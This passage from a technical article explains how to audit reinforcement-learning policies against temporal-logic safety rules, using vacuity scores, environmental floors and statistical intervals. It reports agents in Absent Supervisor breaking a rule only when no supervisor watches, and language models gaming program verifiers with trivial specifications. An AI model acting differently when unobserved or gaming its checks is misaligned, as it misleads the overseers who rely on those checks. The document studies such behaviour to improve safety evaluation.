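| SGW9: runs that found a satisfying policy | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 | 28 of 28 |
| SGW15: runs that found a satisfying policy | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Absent Supervisor: satisfaction probability | 0.5 in all 50 runs | 0.5 in all 50 runs | 1 in all 50 runs |

On the two larger grids, the checks went up to 1 million episodes for the task reward and 2 million for the sparse reward, while shaping needed at most 3,000. The specifications can therefore be satisfied, and the failures come from the reward. The sparse reward probably fails because an agent earns nothing until it happens to satisfy the whole formula, which may never happen on a task this long. The bomb clause has no vacuity score for those 56 policies, so entering a 0 or a 1 for them in a results table would be a mistake.

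Absent Supervisor is a different kind of case. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether this is one of them. A shortcut to the goal crosses a punishment tile, which costs the agent 30 points if the supervisor is present and nothing otherwise. The designers want the agent to take the long way round in both cases. Bacchiani writes this as

$$\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{goal} \;\land\; \mathsf{G}(\mathit{supervisor\_absent} \rightarrow \neg\mathit{punishment}).$$

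According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which uses the same gridworld, an unsupervised agent earns 47 by the shortcut and 41 by the long way. An agent that takes the shortcut only when unsupervised therefore averages 44, compared with 41 for one that always goes round, and it breaks the rule in exactly the unsupervised half. By this arithmetic, the best policy for the task reward achieves 0.5, and further training would not raise it. This does not explain the sparse-reward result, since always going round would earn the full reward. Bacchiani used standard training runs of up to 10,000 episodes for the task reward and 50,000 for the sparse one, plus some larger checks, and classes both results as failures of learning. The task-reward result seems better described as a conflict between two objectives.

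Language models have the same problem. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning in Absent Supervisor immediately took the shortcut and never discovered the safe path. The safe path wasn't hard to follow, but the models were initially biased toward heading for the goal, so they didn't explore enough to find it.

### Two satisfaction probabilities and their ratio

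For a policy $\pi$ with a satisfaction probability above zero, Bacchiani defines the conditional vacuity of an occurrence ψ as

$$V_\psi(\pi) = 1 - \Pr[\,I(\psi,\tau) = 1 \mid \tau \models \varphi\,],$$

where $I(\psi,\tau)$ is 1 if the trace exercises ψ. A score of 0 means that ψ mattered in every satisfying episode, and a score of 1 means that it mattered in none (or in a set of episodes with probability zero).

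The definition reduces to something easier to compute. Let $\varphi_s$ be the strengthened formula. A satisfying episode that does not exercise ψ is one that also satisfies $\varphi_s$, so

$$V_\psi(\pi) = \Pr[\tau \models \varphi_s \mid \tau \models \varphi] = \frac{\Pr[\tau \models \varphi_s \text{ and } \tau \models \varphi]}{\Pr[\tau \models \varphi]}.$$

Every trace that satisfies $\varphi_s$ also satisfies φ, which makes the second condition in the numerator redundant:

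$$V_\psi(\pi) = \frac{P_{\text{sat}}(\pi,\varphi_s)}{P_{\text{sat}}(\pi,\varphi)}.$$

Bacchiani doesn't write the score in this form, but it follows from the definition. Anyone with a program that calculates or estimates satisfaction probability can run it once per formula and divide the results. The difference between the two probabilities is also useful because it is the probability that an episode satisfies the specification and exercises ψ.

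Some policies, including Bacchiani's, take the monitor's current state as an input. Bacchiani's do so because training used pairs of an environment state and the formula still outstanding. In the second run, when the program checks $\varphi_s$, the policy must still receive the monitor state for $\varphi$. Otherwise it may act differently, and the ratio would then compare two different behaviours.

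Absent Supervisor shows why the score should be reported with the satisfaction probability. Replacing *punishment* with true turns the clause into G ¬*supervisor_absent*, which holds only in supervised episodes. The following scores are calculated from the published satisfaction probabilities, on the assumption that the policies trained on task reward break the rule whenever it applies.

| Policy trained with | $P_{\text{sat}}$ of φ | $P_{\text{sat}}$ of $\varphi_s$ | Conditional vacuity |
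|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Acceptance-distance shaping | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first policy scores 1, the same as an agent on the frozen lake that always goes around *act*. Yet the policy met the situation that the rule governs in half of its episodes and broke the rule each time. Those episodes dropped out of the calculation because they did not satisfy φ. Counting how often the trigger occurs and how often the policy then complies would distinguish this policy from the frozen-lake agent. The second policy always obeys the rule but scores 0.5, because no policy can influence whether the supervisor turns up.

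### Calculating the score exactly

Exact calculation relies on progression, a method for working out the outstanding formula after each step. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Formulas and Reward Machines* (2021) sets out the rules, which go back to Bacchus and Kabanza. If $l$ is the set of labels that are true at the current step, then:

- a label $p$ becomes true if it is in $l$, and false if it isn't;
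- "not", "and" and "or" stay where they are, and the rules apply to the parts they connect;
- X ψ becomes ψ;
- ψ U χ becomes prog(χ) ∨ (prog(ψ) ∧ (ψ U χ)), where prog(ψ) is the result of applying the rules to ψ.

As special cases, F ψ becomes prog(ψ) ∨ F ψ, so ψ must hold either at this step or at a later one, and G ψ becomes prog(ψ) ∧ G ψ. At the last step, the finite-trace definitions of the operators determine whether the formula holds.

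When the agent steps on the activation square, these rules produce the obligation F *reset*. In the clause G(¬*act* ∨ F *reset*), ¬*act* becomes false and F *reset* becomes false ∨ F *reset*, which simplifies to F *reset*. The whole clause becomes F *reset* ∧ G(¬*act* ∨ F *reset*). The strengthened clause, G ¬*act*, becomes false at the same step and stays false whatever the agent does afterwards. On the path through *act*, the monitor for the strengthened formula therefore rejects the episode at the activation square, while the monitor for the original formula continues and eventually accepts.

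The outstanding formula contains everything about the past that still matters to the verdict. The next pair of state and outstanding formula therefore depends only on the current pair and the action, as Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021), in *LTL2Action*, exploit when they train agents to follow formulas. The pairs are the states of a new Markov decision process, the product. With a fixed policy and $\rho$ for the outstanding formula, let $p_t(s,\rho)$ be the probability that the episode ends in acceptance from state $s$ at step $t$. A program sets it to 1 or 0 at step $H$, according to the verdict, and works backwards:

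$$p_t(s,\rho) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s,t) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; p_{t+1}\big(s', \text{prog}(\rho, L(s'))\big).$$

Averaging the values at step 0 over the starting states gives $P_{\text{sat}}$. The labels in the formula are those of $s'$, the square where the agent actually lands. Bacchiani stresses this point for stochastic environments such as slippery ice, where a program that uses the label of the square the agent is leaving would assign the obligation to the wrong episodes.

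The extra work is small for short specifications. The part of the FrozenLake formula still to be satisfied can take only five forms, one for when the agent has already failed and four for the combinations of whether it has reached the goal and whether it still has to visit *reset*. On a grid of 25 squares, that makes at most 125 pairs of square and form per step. Longer formulas can have far more forms. *LTLf Synthesis on Probabilistic Systems* (2020) instead compiles the whole formula into a finite automaton first and then combines that with the environment. Its method searches for the policy most likely to reach an accepting state, whereas an auditor already has the policy and only needs its probability of reaching one.

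### Estimating the score from sampled episodes

Without a model of the environment, a reviewer can estimate vacuity by running episodes. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 independent episodes satisfy the specification, and 912 of those also satisfy the strengthened formula. The estimated vacuity is 912/950 = 0.96. The other 38 episodes satisfy the specification only because of the clause.

Both monitors should be run on the same episodes. If the counts of 912 and 950 came from separate batches of 1,000, the ratio would still be 0.96, but its margin of error would be nearly twice as wide, and vacuity could come out above 1 by chance. Using one batch also lets the reviewer pick out the 38 episodes that make up the difference, which are worth watching.

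To attach an interval, treat each of the 950 satisfying episodes as a trial that either exercised the clause or didn't. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, compare methods for this problem and recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval. For $m$ exercising episodes out of $k$, its 95% limits are

$$\big[\,B(0.025;\, m,\, k-m+1),\;\; B(0.975;\, m+1,\, k-m)\,\big],$$

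where $B(q; a, b)$ is the value below which a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$ has probability $q$. With $m = 38$ and $k = 950$, the clause does work in between 2.8% and 5.5% of satisfying episodes, and the vacuity lies between about 0.945 and 0.972.

The choice of interval method matters more here than in most evaluations. The textbook interval, which adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard error, covers the true value less often than its stated confidence level for many probabilities. Budde and colleagues class it as unsound, along with the popular Wilson interval. If no episode exercised the clause, the textbook interval for vacuity would shrink to the single point 1. The Okamoto bound is always valid but can be too wide. For 950 episodes its margin is about 0.044, regardless of how many exercised the clause, so in the example the interval would reach 1 even though 38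 episodes did.

If none of $k$ sampled satisfying episodes exercises the clause, the true share $q$ of satisfying episodes that do could still be above zero. The probability of seeing no such episode is $(1-q)^k$, which falls to 5% when $q$ is about $3/k$. Zero out of 950 therefore means, at 95% confidence, that the clause matters in at most about 0.32% of satisfying episodes. If the share were just under that bound, a million satisfying episodes in deployment would include about 3,000 in which satisfaction depends on behaviour that no test showed.

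The $k$ in that bound counts only satisfying episodes. A policy that succeeds 5% of the time produces around 50 satisfying episodes per 1,000, so a count of zero is still consistent with a true share of up to about 6%. Reviewers should also fix the number of episodes beforehand. Budde and colleagues explain that checking the interval after every episode and stopping once it is narrow enough invalidates the guarantee, even with Clopper-Pearson, because the estimate and the width of the interval are correlated.

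These measurements describe one trained policy, and another training run may produce a different one. If the environment is deterministic, has one starting state and the policy always chooses the same action in the same situation, every episode produces the same trace. The vacuity of such a policy is either 0 or 1, and the only variation to measure is between training runs. Bacchiani therefore computes confidence intervals by resampling whole policies. The counts for the two larger grids are also uncertain. By the Clopper-Pearson formula, 0 of 28 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 12%, and 0 of 11 with up to 28%. The contrast with shaping still holds, since 11 of 11 implies a rate of at least 71%.

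### Idle in every run, or only in some

Hardware and software testers faced a version of this problem before anyone applied it to learned policies. In *Vacuity in testing*, Ball and Kupferman (2008) start from a test suite, a chosen set of inputs on which the system meets its specification. The suite passes vacuously if some occurrence of a subformula has no effect in any run, meaning that every run also satisfies the specification strengthened at that occurrence. Checking one occurrence takes polynomial time, because it only requires evaluating a formula on each run.

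Ball and Kupferman distinguish strong from weak vacuity. In strong vacuity, no run of the system can exercise some part of the specification, so something the specification's author expected can't happen. In weak vacuity, the chosen tests don't exercise that part, either because no run can or because more tests are needed. A sampled vacuity of 1 for a policy could have either cause, and the exact calculation shows which one applies to that policy in that environment.

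In their example, a circuit must acknowledge every request immediately or within the next two steps. Three test runs pass, and together they use every transition in the circuit, which most testers would regard as good coverage. But no run uses the monitor's transition for an acknowledgment that arrives without a new request. The circuit cannot produce such an acknowledgment. If it doesn't answer a request immediately, it won't respond until it receives another, and a test with a single request would expose this bug.

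A suite of episodes is judged non-vacuous if a single run exercises the clause, just as one interesting witness is enough in model checking. The verdict on a learned policy therefore depends on the number of episodes run. If a policy exercises a clause in one episode per 1,000, a suite of 1,000 episodes has a 63% chance of including at least one such episode, and a suite of 10,000 is almost certain to, although the policy's vacuity is the same in both cases.

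The two standards can give very different results, as tests of a simulated automatic transmission show. One requirement says that after a shift into first gear, the car must stay in that gear for 2.5 seconds. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) reports that this trigger never occurred in 1,994 of 2,000 simulated runs. It did occur in the other six, so the trigger was not idle in every run, but 99.7% of the runs did not test the requirement. For another requirement, about engine speed and vehicle speed, the trigger never occurred in 97 of 307 runs. These shares are out of all runs, including any that broke the requirement, so the conditional vacuity must be at least as high.

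Counting every run in which any part of the formula was idle would overstate vacuity. Suppose the formula is F *blue* ∨ F *magenta*, and one run visits only blue and the next only magenta. Each run leaves one half of the formula idle, but neither half is idle in both, and nothing is wrong with the formula or the policy. An auditor therefore has to fix one occurrence in the formula before counting the runs in which it is idle. The transmission paper states as a theorem that if a formula contains an "or", every satisfying run leaves some label idle. That is too strong, because a run that is on blue at the first step and magenta at the second satisfies G(*blue* ∨ *magenta*) and needs both labels, just as the path through *act* exercises all four labels of the FrozenLake formula. The published proof checks the replacement at only one moment, but the replacement changes the label at every moment.

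### Neural networks and continuous states

Exact values can be computed even when the policy is a neural network. Fixing the policy removes all choices from the environment, leaving a Markov chain that a model checker can analyse. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) connects neural-network policies to Storm, a model checker for probabilistic systems, by querying the network while Storm builds its model. Storm can also restrict itself to the relevant part of the chain, according to *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), which helps when the policy visits only a small fraction of the states. The method requires a formal model of the environment, and the part to be checked must be small enough to enumerate.

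For a robot arm or a camera-driven agent, usually only a simulator is available, so satisfaction probability and vacuity have to be estimated from simulated episodes, with intervals like those above. The monitor's verdict on each episode is still exact, as Bacchiani notes. Rare triggers require many episodes. If the clause matters in one satisfying episode out of 10,000, a reviewer needs about 30,000 satisfying episodes for a 95% chance of seeing it matter once, and may do better to start episodes in situations that force the trigger.

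Other parts of the audit are harder to carry out with a deep network and no model. On the small grids, Bacchiani could compare each learner with the exact optimum to tell whether training had finished. Without that comparison, a policy that never satisfies the specification may have had too little training or an unsuitable reward, or the specification may be impossible to satisfy. The lowest vacuity that any policy could achieve must also be estimated, which is harder than estimating the vacuity of the policy under test because it concerns every possible policy.

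Continuous quantities also need thresholds before they can serve as labels, and thresholds can overlap. In F(*speed* > 100 ∨ F *speed* > 80), an example from the transmission paper with its time limits removed, the first label never matters because any run that exceeds 100 also exceeds 80. A solver won't detect this unless its input states that *speed* > 100 implies *speed* > 80. The measured vacuity of the first label will be 1 for every policy, which a reviewer could mistake for avoidance. The paper's remedy is to divide the scale into ranges that don't overlap before checking the formula.

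When the agent sees only images, the labels may come from a trained model. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) describes a system that learns the labelling function together with the policy. If that function fails to recognise the activation square, an episode that crosses the square produces the same trace as one that goes around it. The vacuity score then rises although the policy hasn't changed, and no interval computed from the traces will account for that error. Before relying on the score, a reviewer would have to check the labels by hand on a sample of episodes, including some in which the trigger is known to have occurred.

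## Telling whether the environment or the policy made the clause idle

A conditional vacuity of 1 can come from a policy that avoided the trigger or from an environment that never offered one. To tell these apart, Bacchiani compares the policy's score with the lowest score that any acceptable policy could get in the same environment, the environmental floor:

$$V_\psi^{\min}(\eta) = \min_{\pi:\; P_{\text{sat}}(\pi,\varphi)\,\ge\,\eta} V_\psi(\pi).$$

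The reviewer chooses η, the lowest satisfaction probability at which a policy still counts as acceptable. Subtracting the floor from a policy's own score gives its excess:

$$G_\psi^{\min}(\pi) = V_\psi(\pi) - V_\psi^{\min}(\eta).$$

An excess of zero means no acceptable policy would exercise the clause in a larger share of its successes. For *reset* on the frozen lake, Bacchiani computes a floor of 0, because the path through *act* satisfies the specification and needs *reset*. A policy that always goes around *act* scores 1, so its excess is also 1, and none of its vacuity is due to the map.

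### An alarm that sounds in one episode out of five

The floor can also lie between 0 and 1, as a made-up example shows. A robot has to deliver a parcel in an office building and must call at the front desk if it hears an alarm:

$$\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{delivered} \;\land\; \mathsf{G}(\mathit{alarm} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\mathit{desk}).$$

At step 3, a siren sounds in the main corridor with probability 0.2. The label *alarm* is true only if the robot is in the corridor when the siren sounds. The robot can instead wait in a side room until step 3 has passed, and it has time for both errands either way. Like *reset* on the lake, *desk* matters only in episodes where the trigger occurs, which here means that the robot hears the siren.

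| Policy | Satisfaction probability | Conditional vacuity | Excess over the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the corridor and obeys the rule | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Tosses a fair coin between corridor and side room | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Always hides in the side room | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

No policy can make the siren sound more often, so with η set to 1 the lowest possible vacuity score is 0.8. The corridor robot's high score is therefore due to the environment and not its policy. The robot in the side room, however, has a policy that keeps it from hearing any of the alarms it could have heard.

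The size of the excess depends on how often the trigger occurs by chance. If the siren sounded in 1% of episodes, the floor would be 0.99 and the hiding robot's excess only 0.01, which looks negligible even though the robot still avoids every alarm. Dividing the excess by one minus the floor corrects for this, giving the hiding robot a score of 1 in both buildings. Bacchiani does not use this ratio, but it is easy to compute from the same two numbers unless the floor is 1, in which case no policy can have any excess.

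A lower η can also make the floor misleading. Suppose the reviewer accepts a satisfaction probability of η = 0.9. A robot could stay in the corridor, obey every alarm, and deliberately fail to deliver the parcel in one of every eight episodes without an alarm. It satisfies the specification in 90% of episodes and the strengthened formula in 70%, so its vacuity is 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. This is lower than the obedient robot's 0.8 only because the robot fails more often when there is no alarm. In this building the floor is 1 − 0.2/η, which falls to 0 at η = 0.2, where the robot delivers parcels only after an alarm.

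Reviewers can limit this effect by setting η close to the satisfaction probability of the policy under review. They can also compute the highest probability with which any acceptable policy both satisfies the specification and exercises the clause. Failing on purpose can't raise this probability, which is 0.2 for every η in the example.

### Computing the floor

Written as a ratio of satisfaction probabilities, with $\varphi_s$ for the strengthened formula, the floor is

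$$V_\psi^{\min}(\eta) = \min_\pi \frac{P_{\text{sat}}(\pi,\varphi_s)}{P_{\text{sat}}(\pi,\varphi)} \quad\text{subject to}\quad P_{\text{sat}}(\pi,\varphi) \ge \eta.$$

Češka, Junges and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families* that we can't minimize the numerator and maximize the denominator separately and then divide, because one policy has to produce both numbers. Suppose that on the frozen lake the path through *act* now crosses slippery ice, where the agent falls into a hole half the time, while the path around *act* is safe. The path through *act* has the smallest numerator, 0, and the path around it has the largest denominator, 1, so dividing them would give a floor of 0. But a policy with a satisfaction probability of at least 0.8 has to take the safe path at least 60% of the time, so its vacuity is at least 0.6/0.8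 = 0.75. The best policy here chooses its path at random, so a search over policies that always take the same path would miss it.

The method that Bacchiani uses describes a policy by how often it does each thing. Let $z$ be a combination of the agent's state, the outstanding part of φ and the outstanding part of $\varphi_s$. Let $x_t(z,a)$ be the probability that at step $t$ the agent is in $z$ and takes action $a$. These frequencies can't be negative, and they must satisfy two sets of equations:

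$$\sum_a x_0(z,a) = d_0(z), \qquad \sum_a x_{t+1}(z',a) = \sum_{z,a} P(z' \mid z,a)\, x_t(z,a).$$

The equations on the left fix how often episodes start in each $z$. The equations on the right require the agent to act in each $z'$ exactly as often as it arrives there. Any set of frequencies that meets these conditions belongs to a policy. Dividing $x_t(z,a)$ by its sum over all actions in $z$ gives the probability that the policy takes $a$.

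The satisfaction probability is a sum when written in terms of the frequencies, whereas in terms of the policy's action probabilities it contains long products with one factor for every step. Let $y(z)$ be the probability of arriving in $z$ at the last step. Then $P_{\text{sat}}(\pi,\varphi)$ is the sum of $y(z)$ over every $z$ in which the monitor for $\varphi$ accepts, and $P_{\text{sat}}(\pi,\varphi_s)$ is the same sum for the monitor for $\varphi_s$.

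The ratio of two such sums is still not linear, but for a fixed candidate value $v$ one can multiply out the denominator. Some acceptable policy has a vacuity of at most $v$ exactly when frequencies exist that satisfy

$$P_{\text{sat}}(\pi,\varphi_s) \le v\,P_{\text{sat}}(\pi,\varphi) \quad\text{and}\quad P_{\text{sat}}(\pi,\varphi) \ge \eta.$$

All the conditions are now linear, so a standard linear-programming solver can determine whether any solution exists. If $v$ is achievable, so is every larger value, so bisection can approximate the smallest achievable one. In the office example with η = 1, where the minimum is 0.8, the solver finds no solution at 0.5 or 0.75, then solutions at 0.875 and 0.8125, then none at 0.78125. Twenty checks locate the minimum to within a millionth.

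For the FrozenLake specification, the two monitors can be in seven combined states. With 25 squares, four actions and a limit of eight moves, there are at most 5,600 unknown frequencies, which is a small problem for a modern solver. Bacchiani also uses two shortcuts. The floor is always 0 for root-necessary labels, and if the environment is deterministic, a program can list the possible action sequences. If a deterministic environment also has a single starting state, the floor is always 0 or 1, because one satisfying path that exercises the clause brings it down to 0.

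The definition of the floor does not include the task reward, so the policy that reaches the floor may perform the task much worse than the policy under review. This makes no difference on the frozen lake, where both paths earn the same return. In other environments, a reviewer could add a minimum return as another condition, because expected return is also a sum over the frequencies.

Computing the floor takes less time without the threshold η. Češka and colleagues prove that the highest achievable conditional probability exceeds a value λ exactly when some policy makes the numerator minus λ times the denominator positive. When the conditional probability is that of a satisfying episode exercising the clause, its highest achievable value is one minus the floor. If no path returns to an earlier state, as in a model with a step counter, a program can maximise the difference by working backwards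 from the last step, in time proportional to the size of the model. But without a threshold, the floor in the office building is 0, because of the robot that delivers parcels only after an alarm.

Adding the threshold makes the calculation a multi-objective problem, in which one policy must meet several probability requirements at once. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) shows how to approximate the whole trade-off curve between such requirements in time polynomial in the size of the model. A reviewer who is unsure which η to choose could use that curve to see how the floor changes with η.

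### Taxi: every learner avoids the trigger

In the standard Taxi environment, an agent drives around a small grid, picks up a passenger and drops them off. Bacchiani adds a maintenance rule:

$$\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{dropoff\_success} \;\land\; \mathsf{F}\,\mathit{pickup\_success} \;\land\; \mathsf{G}(\mathit{maintenance\_flag} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\mathit{visit\_R}).$$

When the taxi enters a certain situation, the maintenance flag is raised, and the taxi must then return to the maintenance location, R, before the episode ends after 22 steps. Bacchiani trained five agents with each of the three rewards. All learned to deliver the passenger and none raised the flag, so *visit_R* had a vacuity of 1 in every learned policy.

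Bacchiani classifies this result as "invariance", which the preprint describes as the case in which the environment already fixes the clause's role. The criterion is looser than this description, because a case qualifies if the floor shows that the clause's role is forced or if all the learners behave alike. The preprint reports a floor for *reset* on the frozen lake but none for Taxi, so the Taxi label is based on the learners' behaviour.

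The fact that all fifteen agents avoid the trigger doesn't show that the environment forced them to. Raising the flag adds a task, which makes success harder to find by trial and error, so all three rewards may lead to avoidance even on a map that permits either choice. Five runs per reward is also a small sample. If none of the five produces a flag-raising policy, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval still allows for a reward that produces one in up to 52% of training runs.

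The missing calculation is simple if Taxi has a single starting state. A program would search for a route of at most 22 steps that picks up the passenger, drops them off, raises the flag and afterwards visits R. If such a route exists, the floor is 0 and the agents avoided a flag they could have raised. If none exists, the floor is 1. The search would then be worth repeating with a longer limit, because the cause may be the 22-step deadline rather than the street layout, and a deployed taxi may have more time.

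The answer affects what a reviewer should do next. For cases of invariance, Bacchiani advises engineers to document the clause's role as a property of the environment and not to credit the training method. If the floor for Taxi turned out to be 0, that documentation would be wrong. Its readers might skip the tests that force the trigger, although no one has seen whether these taxis would drive to R once the flag was up. The preprint's summary of the label lists "zero-cost rerouting" as one way a clause's role becomes fixed, and applies this to an OfficeWorld task where such a detour avoids the hazard. But the detour is optional, so the environment doesn't force the agent to avoid the hazard either.

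In environments too large for linear programming, Bacchiani suggests estimating the floor by sampling or with learning-based verification. If someone can train or hand-write an acceptable policy that exercises the clause, the floor is no higher than that policy's vacuity. Failing to find such a policy is only weak evidence of a high floor, since the search may have been poor.

### Water Tank: forced to switch

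The Water Tank environment gives the opposite result. A controller opens and closes a valve and must keep the water level within bounds. After each switch, it must stay in the new mode for a while to prevent rapid switching. For each direction of switching, Bacchiani trained 50 agents with the sparse acceptance reward and 50 with acceptance-distance shaping. The agents satisfied the specification with probability close to 1, and the switching clauses had a vacuity of 0. In the preprint, Bacchiani attributes this to the dynamics, which force the controller to switch modes.

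That explanation is plausible. If the tank fills while the valve is open and drains while it is closed, a controller that never switches will eventually break one of the limits. But a floor of 0 doesn't confirm it. Vacuity is never below 0, so the floor is 0 whenever one acceptable policy scores 0, whether or not other policies could have avoided switching. *Reset* on the frozen lake also has a floor of 0, even though the agent can avoid the trigger there.

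Showing that the environment forces a clause into use requires finding the highest vacuity that any acceptable policy can have. The same linear program computes this maximum with the inequality between the two satisfaction probabilities reversed. If the maximum for Water Tank is 0, every acceptable controller has to switch the valve. If it is above 0, perhaps because an episode can end before the tank fills, some acceptable controllers can leave the valve alone in some episodes. Bacchiani does not report this maximum.

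Together, the floor and the ceiling show how much influence a policy could have in the environment. In the table below, only the FrozenLake floor is published. The other values follow from the environment descriptions, with η = 1.

| Environment and label | Floor | Ceiling | What decides whether the clause does any work |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, *reset* | 0 | 1 | the policy |
| Office building, *desk* | 0.8 | 1 | chance in most episodes, the policy in the rest |
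| Absent Supervisor, *punishment* | 0.5 | 0.5 | chance alone |

### Rules that hold under any policy

Researchers in hardware and software verification had already tried to separate the two causes. *Finding Environment Guarantees* (Chechik, Gheorghiu and Gurfinkel, 2007) uses the example of a traffic-light controller that must eventually turn the light green whenever a car trips a sensor. If a bug in the model of the street keeps the sensor off, the requirement holds vacuously because of the environment. If the controller has to activate the sensor and never does, a vacuity check gives the same result, but the fault is in the controller.

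They therefore define an environment guarantee as a property that stays true whatever component replaces the controller. Trying every possible component is infeasible, but for requirements that concern all possible runs, it is enough to try one whose outputs can change arbitrarily at every step. That component can do anything the others can, so a property that holds with it holds with all of them.

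Chechik and colleagues applied this test to a published model of TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system on airliners that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They treated the pilot's own aircraft as the component and the other aircraft as its environment. Four properties held in the full model, and three of them still held after they removed the rules for the pilot's own aircraft. One of the three was that the system never switches straight from "climb faster" to "descend faster", which the aircraft's own logic ought to ensure. The result exposed an error in the model, which had been simplified so much that the other aircraft determined the advice.

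The fourth property did depend on the aircraft's own logic, but a vacuity check flagged its trigger as idle. An engineer relying on vacuity alone would have been suspicious of the one property that the component helped to secure. The new test took about 4 to 6 seconds per property, compared with 20 to 41 for the full model.

The test carries over to reinforcement learning if the policy can choose any action at any time. In an environment with chance events, the test uses the lowest probability with which any policy satisfies the clause. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define this minimum as one of the standard quantities that a probabilistic model checker computes. If it is 1, the environment guarantees the clause. In the office building it is 0.8, because a robot that stands in the corridor and ignores every siren still complies in the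 80% of episodes without a siren.

This minimum and the environmental floor can lead to different conclusions because the minimum includes policies that violate the other clauses, while the floor covers only policies that satisfy the whole specification. Suppose that a taxi can't deliver its passenger on time once it raises the maintenance flag. A taxi could still raise the flag and ignore it, so the environment doesn't guarantee the maintenance rule. But every taxi that satisfies the whole specification must avoid raising the flag, so the floor is 1.

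The reverse happens if a current under the ice always carries the agent from *act* to *reset* with time to spare. The rule then holds under every policy, even though a path through *act* exercises *reset* and has a vacuity of 0. A reviewer who looked only at vacuity would credit the policy for what the current did, so the minimum is worth computing even for clauses that the traces show in full use.

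### Separating inputs from outputs in the logs

Computing a floor or a guarantee requires a model of the environment. *Interface-Aware Signal Temporal Logic* (Ferrère, Nickovic and colleagues, 2019) proposes a method that works on recorded runs instead. The engineer declares which signals are inputs to the system and which are outputs, and a program checks whether the inputs alone settled the result.

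Ferrère and colleagues give the example of a system that must answer every request with a grant within 2 time units. A request occurs when one signal reaches 4, and a grant when another does. In one recorded run, the request signal peaks at 5 and the grant signal at 1. The usual measure of how badly the run fails is −1, because lowering the request signal by 1 would remove the requests and make the requirement vacuously true. Measured at the output, the failure is −3, because the grant signal peaks 3 below the threshold. In another run, the request signal stays at least 2 below the threshold, so no change to the output could break the requirement unless the input also changed by 2. They call this distance the input vacuity and prove that when it is positive, the requirement holds whatever the system does.

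The office building shows how this applies to a policy. Suppose the logs record the siren as an input, even when the robot can't hear it, and the robot's position as an output. The rule becomes

$$\mathsf{G}\big((\mathit{siren} \land \mathit{corridor}) \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\mathit{desk}\big).$$

In about 80% of the hiding robot's episodes, the siren stays silent and the rule holds wherever the robot goes. In the other 20%, the siren sounds and the rule holds only because the robot is in the side room. The reviewer got these shares without a model, and they match the floor of 0.8 and the excess of 0.2. The reviewer has to check this clause alone, because whether the parcel is delivered always depends on the robot.

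The method is less useful on a fixed map. Every label on the frozen lake depends on where the agent goes, so there are no inputs, and the method attributes any idle clause to the agent. That happens to be correct for *reset*, but it would be wrong for a taxi that couldn't raise the flag and still finish on time, because the method lets the outputs take any value, including values that the walls or the deadline make impossible. The method also keeps the inputs fixed while the outputs vary, which is unrealistic if the robot's behaviour can set off the siren.

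### When a shield does the work

Some agents act through a shield, a program that blocks or replaces actions that are too likely to break a safety rule. Pranger and Könighofer describe pre-shields, which remove unsafe actions before the agent chooses, and post-shields, which replace an unsafe choice with a safe action. *RECREG*, a method by Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), trains a backup policy that takes over from the reward-seeking task policy whenever the proposed action carries too much risk.

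A satisfaction probability measured with the shield on describes the learner and the shield together. In *RECREG*, for example, the safety guarantee covers the combined policy. To the learner, the shield is part of the environment, and Bacchiani's audit treats it that way. If the shield is perfect, even a learner that acts at random will obey the safety rule, so the rule is an environment guarantee in the sense of Chechik and colleagues. The clause may still have low vacuity, because the combined system meets the trigger and responds correctly.

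How often a post-shield intervenes gives a rough measure of how much of the compliance is due to the learner. This rate should be calculated over the occasions when the learner could have gone wrong. Suppose the trigger occurs in 100 of 1,000 episodes and the shield replaces an action in 90 of those 100. The shield intervened in only 9% of all episodes, but the learner complied without help in only 10% of the episodes where the trigger occurred. If a shield never intervenes, the learner may be well behaved or may never have met the trigger.

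Some interventions also prevent no violation. A shield acts when the estimated risk passes a threshold, and some of the actions it replaces would not have led to a violation. With a pre-shield there are no interventions to count, because the agent cannot propose a forbidden action. In both cases, a reviewer can run the learner in simulation with the shield off and compare its satisfaction probability and vacuity with those of the shielded system.

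## How the training reward changes whether a clause is exercised

If the environmental floor shows that an acceptable policy could have exercised a clause, the environment doesn't explain why the policy under review never did, but the training reward might. Some rewards built from a specification make avoiding a clause easier to learn than complying with it, and others give more reward for avoidance.

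A sparse acceptance scheme gives the same reward for both paths on the frozen lake, but the path around *act* is easier to find by trial and error. Suppose an exploring agent reaches the goal safely 12 times. It misses *act* in nine of those episodes and crosses it in the other three, but it then visits *reset* in only one of the three. The agent therefore receives the reward ten times, nine of them for going around *act*.

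Language models that learn from a program verifier face a similar incentive. *SpecRL* (2026) trains models to write specifications for existing programs. A model can write "requires false", which limits the specification to inputs that can't exist, so the verifier accepts it whatever the program does. The training method gives this trivial annotation a reward of zero because it could otherwise earn more than a meaningful attempt that fails verification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports a model that exploited weak specifications, sometimes by writing programs that always return the same constant. These models worked on program text, so they are only an analogy for an agent that walks around a square.

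### Discounting favours the shorter route

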